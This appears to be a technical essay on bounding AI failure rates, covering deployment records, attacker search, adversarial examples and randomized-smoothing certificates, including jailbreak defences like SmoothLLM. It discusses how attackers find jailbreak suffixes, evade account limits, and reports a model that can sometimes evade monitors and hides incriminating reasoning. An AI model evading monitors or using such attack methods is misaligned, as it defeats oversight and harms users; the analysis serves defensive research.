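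A fair comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers needs several adjustments. Waymo must report even minor contact to the regulator, but the police never hear about roughly 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They also give more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They could not adjust for the time of day, and the cities get little snow. Because the crash reports are public, other researchers can repeat the calculation.

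These results are stronger than anything available for language models because crashes with injuries are easy to recognise and the human crash rate provides a natural value for ε, whereas nobody has a comparable human rate for harmful answers. Neither advantage depends much on the number of miles driven.

### Limits of deployment records

A record of past use covers only the versions of the system that produced it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road-safety regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had installed it everywhere. Total miles driven can't show whether the fix worked, since they combine driving before and after the change. Language models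 have even less time to build a record. The conversations that Williams and colleagues studied came from four successive models in about eight months.

Even if the model stays the same, p changes when people use it differently. Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary requests and once in a thousand requests of a new kind. If the new kind grows from 0.01% to 1% of all requests, p rises from about 1.1 in a million to 11 in a million. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

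Waymo's move onto freeways is a larger shift, and its human benchmarks leave out freeways, so comparing its cars with human drivers offers little evidence about how the cars perform there. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways, and within days Waymo issued a recall because some had entered closed freeway lanes, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

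*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but cars running the same software share its faults, as do all copies of a language model. Shared faults can make a good record misleading. If failures are independent and the probability p that a query fails is one in a million, a billion queries will almost always produce between 900 and 1,100 failures. Now suppose the only failures come from an event that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each billion queries and makes a million of them fail at once. The expected number of failures is still 1,000, but 99.9% of billion-query records would show none.

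Some failures never enter the record. Driving past a stopped school bus is clearly unsafe, but Waymo's school bus incidents don't appear in its crash rates because it reported no collisions in them. With language models, a user may not notice that an answer is wrong or that an agent has done something it shouldn't have. Automatic graders find some of these cases, but Williams and colleagues say that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning.

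OpenAI's monitor judged the 54,218 coding tasks by reading Astra's reasoning, but such reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. A developer can measure how many ordinary mistakes a monitor catches and raise the estimated failure rate to account for those it misses. The same correction would be too small for failures that a model tries to hide.

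## Attackers who search for the failing inputs

The failure probability p limits harm only while inputs come from D. An attacker will look for inputs that cause failures and send those. The remaining protection depends on how far the attacker's inputs can depart from D.

### The change-of-distribution bound

Let Q be the distribution of the attacker's inputs, and suppose that Q makes no input more than M times as likely as D does. Then

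> failure probability under Q = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ M × D(x) = M × p,

where both sums run over the failing inputs. If p is one in a million and M is 100, the attacker succeeds at most once in 10,000 tries. An attacker who knows every failing input can reach this limit by making each of them exactly M times as likely, provided that M × p is at most 1. The bound therefore can't be tightened without knowing more about the attacker or the failures.

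M stays small only if the attacker has little control. Suppose D draws 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the attacker can replace one of them after seeing the other 19. No string becomes more than 50,000 times as likely, so M is 50,000. If p is one in a billion, the attacker's chance of success is at most 1 in 20,000. If the attacker controls two tokens, M is 50,000², or 2.5 billion, and the bound rises to 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

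An attacker who can choose any input can send the same input x every time. Then Q(x) is 1 and M is 1/D(x). If x is a failing input, D(x) is at most p, because p includes it. M × p is therefore at least 1, which makes the bound useless against this attacker, however small p is.

A smaller ε doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request, and the developer has tested the model with random suffixes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁴. A model that meets an ε of one in a million could still fail on about 10⁸⁸ of them. To rule out even a single failing suffix, ε would have to be below about 10⁻⁹⁴. Under this D, p is the number of failing suffixes divided by the total, so it can only be that small if it is zero, which makes the probabilistic claim equivalent to the universal one.

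The counting argument that limits black-box testers also applies to black-box attackers trying to find that suffix. If the model behaves identically on all the other suffixes, earlier queries don't help locate the failing one, so the attacker needs on the order of 1/p queries. A tiny p then protects the model, except against someone who already knows the failing input, such as a person who planted it.

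Real models are usually easier to attack, because their scores tend to change gradually as an input gets closer to causing a failure. Guided sampling works for this reason, and an attacker can use the same changes to guide a search. The attacker also has an easier task than the tester, since the attacker needs only one failing input and doesn't have to know how common such inputs are. Once somebody publishes a working input, other people can use it without searching.

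### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who can only draw inputs from D can draw many of them. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | p = one in 10,000 | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
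| 100 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 9.5% |

An attacker who draws n inputs from D and picks one of them, by any rule, makes no input more than n times as likely as it was under D. The change-of-distribution bound therefore applies with M at most n, so the attacker's chance of success is at most n × p.

A rate limit keeps n small. With 100 queries a day and a p of one in a million, a single account has a 3.6% chance of causing a failure within a year. An attacker with a thousand accounts is almost certain to cause one. To keep the chance below 1% over a million attempts, the developer needs a p of about one in 100 million. Supporting that p with random testing takes about 300 million tests without a failure.

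Closing accounts can help more than slowing them down. Suppose a monitor recognises 1% of unsuccessful attacks and closes the account each time. An account then lasts about 100 attempts on average and has about a one in 10,000 chance of success before it is closed. But an attacker who can open 10,000 accounts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Neither measure has any effect on people who can download the model's weights and search on their own computers, or who find an input on a similar model that also works on this one.

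A limit on repeated prompts helps only if the chance of failure comes from how the model samples its answers, because then an attacker could succeed by resending the same prompt. If a few prompts always make the model fail and the rest never do, the attacker has to keep changing the prompt anyway, and the limit has no effect.

Assuming that attempts are independent favors the defender, because a skilled attacker learns from each one. If each failed attempt doubled the next one's chance of success, a p of one in a million would rise to nearly 1 after about 20 attempts. Tests on random draws from D can't show how quickly an attacker learns.

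### Failures close to almost every input

Some attackers must start from an ordinary input and can change it only slightly, because a large change would be obvious. This restriction protects less than it seems to when inputs have many dimensions, meaning numbers that can vary separately. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions.

The reason is a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a draw from a standard normal curve is below a. In the form that *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses, the theorem covers points whose coordinates are independent draws from this curve:

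> If a set has probability Φ(a), the points within distance r of the set have probability at least Φ(a + r).

If each coordinate has standard deviation σ instead of 1, all distances grow by a factor of σ. Suppose the set consists of the failures and has a probability of one in a million. Since Φ(−4.75) is about one in a million, a is about −4.75. Setting r to 4.75 gives Φ(0), which is one half, so at least half of all draws are within about 4.75σ of a failure. All but about one draw in a million are within 9.5σ of a failure.

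These distances are tiny compared with the noise. The squared length of a draw is the sum of 150,528 squares, each with mean σ², so its length is close to σ × √150,528, or 388σ. A change about 1.2% as long as the noise can therefore turn half of the draws into failures.

The best case for the defender is a failure set with a flat boundary, such as all points whose first coordinate is above 4.75σ. Half of all draws have a positive first coordinate, and increasing that coordinate by at most 4.75σ makes them fail. Random noise is spread over all 150,528 coordinates, so nearly all of its length is in coordinates that don't affect the distance to the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into the first coordinate.

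Making failures rarer increases the distance only slowly. When one draw in a billion fails, half of the draws are within 6σ of a failure. When the failure probability is 10⁻⁹⁴, as it is for the single bad suffix, the distance is 20.6σ, about 5% of the length of the noise.

A similar result for text follows from an inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. If a prompt consists of n independently drawn tokens and has probability p of failing, the average prompt is at most √(n × ln(1/p)/2) token replacements away from a failing one. For a p of one in a million, this is 118 tokens in a prompt of 2,000, or 6%. In a prompt of 20 tokens it is 12, or 60%, so the bound is weak for short prompts. Tokens in real prompts depend on each other, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

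### Do these theorems explain real adversarial examples?

In 2018 and 2019, several groups proposed that this geometry explains why accurate image classifiers have so many adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on an artificial task. They trained a network on 50 million points to classify whether a point was on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, which supports a p of at most one in 6.7 million with 95% confidence. A search that moved along the inner sphere, so that the correct answer never changed, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

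Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any model on this task gets a share p of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(p)/√500, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For a p of one in 10 million, that is 0.23. The bound doesn't apply when p is exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable. A simpler network whose structure suited the task reached a perfect solution with the same amount of training data. When trained on only a million points, the simpler network made no errors in 20 million random tests but still had adversarial examples.

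Spheres are not photographs, so Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied images whose pixel values can be anything from 0 to 1. Take a class of images, such as cats, and a classifier that uses the label "cat" for at most half of all possible images. They proved that a random cat is either misclassified or within distance r of an image with another label, with probability at least

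> 1 − U × e^(−2πr²)/(2πr).

U is the class's highest density relative to a uniform distribution over all possible images. If U and r are both 1, the probability is 99.97%, even though two images with 150,528 pixel values can be as far as 388 apart.

The proof uses the change-of-distribution bound, with U in place of M. Very few images are safe under the uniform distribution, and safe images are at most U times as common in the class. But real cat images are nothing like uniformly random pixels. If every pixel value in the class stayed within half of its range, U would be at least 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, and the theorem would imply nothing about changes shorter than about 129, a third of the maximum distance.

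Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the spread of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged handwritten digits to 56 by 56 pixels by repeating each pixel, which gave the digits 3,136 dimensions, about as many as the 3,072 of the photographs in CIFAR-10. Classifiers for the photographs were still much easier to attack than classifiers for the digits, whether or not they had been trained to resist attacks. The researchers called the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change to the input.

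Direct measurements further weakened the geometric explanation. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate from samples how close a set of a given probability must be to the rest of the data. On standard image datasets, they found possible error sets that would leave a classifier much more robust than the best ones trained by then. The geometry alone therefore can't account for most of the vulnerability. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that later estimates strengthened this conclusion and argues that any realistic limit must also take the labels into account. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also says that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

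Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added Gaussian noise to each photograph, so they didn't need to know how real photographs are distributed. The noisy copies of each photograph follow a normal distribution, to which the isoperimetric inequality applies exactly. On the five networks they compared, the nearest errors they could find were almost as far from the noisy copies as the inequality allows, given how often these networks fail in noise.

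The inequality covers the noisy copies, but an attacker usually starts from the clean photograph, which could in principle be far from every failure. If a network failed only on copies with unusually long noise, a typical copy would be about 3.4σ from a failure and the clean photograph about 391σ. Ford and colleagues found that real networks behave more like the flat-boundary case. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, and typical copies were at a distance of 31.4 from the original. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 from the original, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

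People mostly avoid such errors, since they recognise noisy photographs well and invisible changes rarely fool them, but the inequality applies to them too. Suppose a person mislabelled one noisy photograph in a million, with a σ of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of all noisy photographs would then be within a distance of 0.48 of one that the person gets wrong. Spread over 150,528 values, that distance changes each value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255, which is far too little to see. So a person's error rate in such noise must be much lower than one in a million, apart from pictures that are ambiguous anyway. A classifier could avoid nearby errors in the same way, but a small p is not enough, because it would need to make almost no errors in noise.

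### Noise and attacks on the same models

Several experiments have measured both kinds of robustness on the same networks. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues proposed training a classifier to be right under most small changes to a picture instead of all of them. They compared this method with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered by an attack. For each test picture they tried 100 random changes and one standard attack, with the same limit on the change to each pixel.

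| Pictures | Training | Correct with random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 91.3% | 1.3% |
| | Most changes | 93.8% | 0.7% |
| | Adversarial | 84.2% | 47.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Ordinary | 94.3% | 2.7% |
| | Most changes | 94.8% | 3.1% |
| | Adversarial | 91.3% | 44.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Ordinary | 98.8% | 0.01% |
| | Most changes | 99.3% | 26.0% |
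| | Adversarial | 99.1% | 94.5% |

On the digits, the three networks' accuracies in random noise differ by no more than half a percentage point, but their accuracies under attack range from almost zero to 94.5%. On the photographs, the network with the best result in noise has the worst under attack. A low failure rate in noise therefore gives almost no information about how a network performs against an attacker.

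*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed this on a larger scale, with tests of 229 models on seven image datasets. With ordinary training, a ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10 kept the right label under 97.6% of random changes but under none of the attacks from a strong standard suite. Training with random noise raised the figure for random changes to 99.1% and left the figure for attacks at zero. Adversarial training raised them to 99.6% and 46.3%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95% to 84%. The figures for random changes count only photographs that the network classified correctly before any change, while the figures for attacks count all photographs, so the gaps between them are slightly overstated.

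The benchmark's main finding is that networks that resist attacks usually resist noise too, but not the other way round. It also shows that accuracy under attack depends on which attack is used. A network trained by the method of Robey and colleagues was right 33% of the time against one common attack and 0% against another. Accuracy under a known attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

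Choosing a model by its failure probability can lead a developer to pick one that is easier to attack. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, changed adversarial training so that the most extreme examples count for less. On the same type of network, this raised accuracy from 95.3% to 95.5% in moderate noise and from 77.0% to 80.6% in the strongest noise they tried, but lowered accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. They consider this trade intended, because the method aims to reduce the overall share of failures rather than improve the worst case. A developer who looked only at p would prefer the new network and miss its lower accuracy under attack.

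Good results in noise can support a guarantee against attackers if the developer changes the classifier itself, as in randomized smoothing. Poor results can also be a useful warning. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that later attacks had broken, and found that none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A random test, which takes little compute, would have given reason to doubt these defences before anyone designed an attack.

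Language models have had the same problem. In 2025 and 2026, attackers adapted their methods to particular defences and broke many whose failure rates had been near zero in published tests.

### What the weaker claim is still good for

Many hazards involve no attacker. Zhao gives the example of a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, for which engineers specify a probability of failure per demand. The demands come from faults in the plant, and nobody picks those faults to make the shutdown fail. A worst-case requirement would make the engineers spend effort on inputs that may never occur. Mangal and colleagues limited their definition to non-adversarial settings for the same reason.

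Other fields relaxed worst-case requirements in the same way long before machine learning did. Robey and colleagues point to chance-constrained optimisation, which dates from the 1950s and allows a plan to break a constraint with a small probability. They also cite smoothed analysis, which measures an algorithm's performance on slightly randomised inputs instead of the worst ones. Both rest on the idea that most of the difficulty of a worst-case guarantee comes from a few rare cases.

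Robey and colleagues proved this for a simple classification task with two classes, each with normally distributed inputs, and random changes of a limited length. The loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows if the classifier may fail on any fixed share of the changes, however small, but it doesn't shrink if the classifier may fail on none. The weaker claim requires a smaller loss because it leaves out the directions that an attacker would use. With 150,528 dimensions, a flat boundary needs a margin of only 1/82 of the length of the changes to withstand all but one random change in a million, but it needs a margin of the full length to withstand an attacker.

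If an attacker's abilities are limited and well understood, a developer can include the attacker in D, so that p covers deliberate misuse. Suppose 1% of requests come from people who copy known jailbreaks, which work 5% of the time, and the rest are ordinary requests that fail once in a million. Then p is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about one in 2,000. Nearly all of that comes from the jailbreaks, so blocking half of them would almost halve p, while making ordinary failures a thousand times rarer would barely change it.

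The change-of-distribution bound then covers moderate errors in the estimate. If no kind of request turns out to be more than ten times as common as the developer assumed, p is at most ten times as high. The bound does not cover a jailbreak that nobody had invented when the developer chose D. If the same 1% of users switched to a new jailbreak that worked half the time, p would rise to one in 200, even though the model had not changed. Attackers have a reason to switch whenever a developer blocks the jailbreaks in D, so blocking them can make an estimate that includes them outdated.

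## Randomized smoothing certificates

Randomized smoothing gives an input the label that a classifier most often predicts for noisy copies of it. This protects against an attacker who can alter an ordinary input only slightly. If one label leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can alter the result, even if the attacker knows the classifier's weights.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

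Call the original network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when every pixel value receives its own random draw from a normal curve with standard deviation σ:

> g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, and the distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Two pictures at distance 1 could differ by all 255 brightness steps in one pixel, by 25 steps in each of 100 pixels, or by 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

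Suppose f gives label A to at least a share p<sub>A</sub> of the noisy copies of x, and gives every other label to at most a share p<sub>B</sub>. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every picture closer to x than the certified radius

> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal curve's cumulative probability. If σ is 0.5, A wins 80% of the copies and the runner-up wins 10%, then R is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or 0.53. With only two labels, p<sub>B</sub> is 1 − p<sub>A</sub> and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>). A label that wins 99% of the copies then has a radius of 1.16 at the same noise level.

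The theorem does not depend on how f works, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier proposed smoothing as a provable defence, with a proof based on differential privacy, a theory of protecting personal data by adding noise. They also trained the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Bai Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee using information theory. Both proofs certified smaller radii than necessary, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be certified from p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>.

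### Why the worst case is a half-space

The change-of-distribution bound doesn't help here, because moving the centre of the noise makes some pictures arbitrarily more likely than before. The proof instead looks for the base classifier that would lose the most votes. With two labels it goes as follows:

1. Fix a change of length r. For each noisy copy, let t be its distance from x along the direction of the change. Around x, t follows a normal curve centred at 0. Around the altered picture, the curve is centred at r. The noise in all other directions is the same in both cases.
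2. The change multiplies the probability density of a copy by exp((rt − r²/2)/σ²). This ratio rises with t, so copies with a low t become less common.
3. All we know about f is that it gives A to a share p<sub>A</sub> of the copies around x. The f that loses the most votes gives A to the copies with the lowest ratios, which are those with t below some cut-off. Any other choice with the same share around x would swap some of these copies for ones with higher ratios, and A would keep more votes after the change.
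4. The cut-off must be σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>), because a share p<sub>A</sub> of the copies around x lies below it. The worst f therefore gives A to a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.
5. Around the altered picture, A's share under this f is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − r/σ). That is above one half exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>). Every other f does at least as well.

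Step 3 is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). The half-space classifier is a possible f, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p<sub>A</sub> alone. With more than two labels, the same argument shows that the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>) + r/σ), and R is the distance at which the two shares could meet.

Step 5 also limits how often noisy copies fail under attack. If 1% of the copies fail around the original picture, at most 9% fail after the worst change of length σ, and at most 37% after the worst change of length 2σ. To keep the failure rate below one in a million after a change of length σ, a developer would need a rate of about four in a billion around the original picture. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing more generally as a way to bound the average of any bounded function after an attacker shifts the distribution.

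### Computing a certificate

Cohen and colleagues estimate p<sub>A</sub> by random testing:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on p<sub>A</sub>, with an error probability δ of 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and R = σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>). Otherwise abstain.

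The second step needs fresh noise because the procedure used the first sample to choose the label. The procedure sets p<sub>B</sub> to 1 − p<sub>A</sub>, which is always safe but gives a smaller radius when the other votes are split among several labels.

In the best case all 100,000 copies agree. The lower limit is then 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or 0.99993, which gives an R of about 3.8σ. If 99,000 agree, the limit is 0.989 and R falls to 2.3σ. Large radii need many copies even when the vote is unanimous:

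| Certified radius | Copies needed, all with the same label |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |

The zero-failure bound also applies here. Certifying a radius of 5σ requires showing that the base classifier errs on fewer than about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of the input.

### What a certified accuracy means

Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, meaning that the procedure returned the correct label with a certified radius R of at least 0.5 for 49% of 500 test photographs. This figure describes photographs drawn from the test set, and the sample size leaves an uncertainty of about four percentage points either way.

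Each certificate also has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky noise. Over 500 photographs, that is at most half a wrong certificate on average. If a certificate is right, it covers every change shorter than 0.5, including changes that no known attack would find. The claim therefore covers every choice the attacker could make within that limit, but it is probabilistic over the photographs and the check's noise.

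The same classifier correctly labeled 67% of unaltered photographs. So about 18% of the photographs were correctly labeled but had no certificate at this radius, and an attack within that radius may or may not exist for each of them.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still change its label after a tiny alteration, so a developer who certifies a model and then deploys it without the vote loses the guarantee. Voting takes less computation than certifying. With 100 noisy copies of each photograph, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds each and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

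An attacker can exploit these abstentions. The theorem covers the label that would win with unlimited copies, and near the edge of the radius that label may win by a very small margin. A change slightly shorter than R could therefore make the system abstain most of the time, though it would rarely cause a wrong label.

A certificate is still useful to someone who receives a picture that may have been altered, because distance is symmetric. If the received picture has an R of 0.5 and the attacker's change was smaller than that, the smoothed classifier would have given the original the same label, though that label may be wrong.

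### Progress since 2019

Most of the later improvement comes from removing the noise before classifying. Denoised smoothing passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean pictures from noisy ones, and then through an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as the base classifier.

The denoiser's mistakes can make its output look unlike the pictures that the classifier learned from. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes the denoised picture as confusing as possible to the classifier, then train the classifier to label that picture correctly.

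No single noise level σ suits every radius, because more noise allows a larger R but makes the classifier err more often. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed model to choose σ for each image. The certificate stays valid as long as that model gives the same σ everywhere within the certified distance, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

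| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | – | 19% | 12% |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% | – |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 1 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | – |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per picture | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

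The two middle rows of denoised smoothing come from Sun and colleagues' own tests of an existing method. The entry at radius 2 is zero because they used 10,000 copies, which can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Choosing σ for each picture gave one classifier with certificates at all four radii, although at each radius one of the fixed values of σ did better.

Hedayatnia and colleagues' figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 photographs, so the 95% interval at radius 0.5 runs from about 64% to 82%. The last three radii in their full results, from 2 to 3, use a different σ from the first three, so no single classifier achieves the whole row.

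### What smoothing costs

Smoothing makes classifiers less accurate even when nobody attacks them. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the large version of BEiT, an image classifier, is 88.6% accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs. When Sun and colleagues applied denoised smoothing to a BEiT model of this kind, they measured accuracies of 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1, counting abstentions as errors.

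Randomized smoothing also multiplies the computation. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Using fewer copies is faster but gives a smaller certified radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that 100 copies gave, on average, about half the radius of 10,000. Running the copies in parallel on four graphics processors took 2.8 seconds for 100 copies and 38 seconds for 1,000.

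The guarantee is weakest against attackers who may change every pixel value by a small amount. If an attacker changes each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by one brightness step, the change has a length of √150,528/255, or about 1.5. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers such changes only up to a third of a step. Covering changes of 8 steps, a common limit in attack research, would require a radius of 12.2. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, certifying that radius would require a σ of 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

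In 2020 Avrim Blum, Aounon Kumar, Greg Yang and their respective colleagues showed that changing the shape of the noise doesn't remove this problem. If a certificate uses only how often the model predicts each label under noise, the largest per-pixel change it can certify against shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values, unless the noise grows to compensate.

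Cohen and colleagues had already argued that the noise can grow with resolution, because a classifier can handle more of it in larger pictures. When a picture is enlarged from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224, each old pixel becomes a block of 16, and averaging a block divides the noise by four. The classifier can therefore handle a σ four times as large, and R grows by the same factor. A fixed change to every pixel value also becomes four times as long, so the per-pixel guarantee doesn't shrink at higher resolution but remains as weak as it was for the small picture.

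Another possible way around the limit is to use more information about the base classifier than its votes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests using bounds on how quickly the classifier's scores can change. These bounds require access to the weights and are hard to calculate for large networks, so randomized smoothing would lose some of its generality.

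### Noise for text

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, because a token is an entry in a list. Adding 0.3 to entry 5,000 doesn't produce a token, and entry 5,001 may be an unrelated word. A developer can instead add noise to the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but R is then a distance between vectors. Swapping one word for another can change the vectors by more than R, so the certificate may not cover even a single edit. Seferis and colleagues call choosing a suitable distribution of noisy prompts an open problem.

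Researchers have instead made random changes to the text itself and measured an attack by the number of characters or tokens it edits. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes a chapter on SmoothLLM, one of the first defences of this kind for chatbots. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the user gets one of the answers with the majority label.

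SmoothLLM's certificate covers prompts that end in an adversarial suffix, a string added to make the model comply. It assumes the attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. The developer can then calculate how often a randomly altered copy of the prompt has that many changed suffix characters, and how likely it is that most copies are harmless. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't need this assumption, since it limits only the size of the attacker's change.

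In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it fails. The attack success rate falls gradually as more characters change, but it doesn't reach zero. They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed.

In their worked example, the developer wants to stop at least 95% of attacks found by GCG, a method that uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix. For Llama 2, changing six characters brings the fitted success rate below 5%, so k is 6 and ε is 0.05. Take a prompt of 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and change 24 characters at random:

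- A copy changes at least six suffix characters 97.8% of the time.
- The attack fails in at least 95% of those copies, so at least 92.9% of all copies are harmless.
- With ten copies, the chance that at least five are harmless is above 99.99%.

The last step requires ε to hold for each attack separately, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from success rates across many attacks. Suppose 5% of suffixes still work after any change to their characters, and the other 95% always fail once changed. The average success rate would be 5%, but voting would stop only 95% of these attacks, no matter how many copies the developer used. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, which is consistent with a few such suffixes.

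The certificate also covers only attackers who don't adapt to the defence. Persuasion-based attacks survive more misspellings than GCG's suffixes do, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that these attacks need a higher k. The measured ε doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for prompts that survive random changes.

### Hiding and deleting tokens

A certificate for text can do without assumptions about the attack if the random changes often remove everything the attacker did. Suppose a prompt has N tokens and the defence shows the model a random k of them. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the model sees none of the replacements with probability

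> ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of N. In those cases the attacked prompt looks identical to the original. The winning label can therefore lose at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a defence for Llama-3-8B on this idea in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Language models perform poorly on prompts with many missing tokens, so the researchers first train the model on prompts with randomly hidden tokens, which they call "noise-augmented alignment". They never hide the system prompt or other fixed parts of the template.

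The theorem stated by Cheng and colleagues certifies too much. The winning label's lead can shrink by 2(1 − ρ), because the votes it loses can all go to the runner-up. The paper's proof derives this figure, but the theorem and the algorithm require only a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ. For example, suppose a model refuses a request unless it sees one particular token. If the defence keeps 70% of the tokens in each copy and an attacker replaces another token with that one, 70% of the copies contain it and the vote flips. No general certificate can cover even one replaced token at this setting, yet Cheng and colleagues report a median certified radius of eight.

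A unanimous vote holds only if ρ is above one half. For a 100-token prompt, this gives the limits in the third column. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shows how much hiding tokens lowers performance.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof supports | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens | 48.6% |
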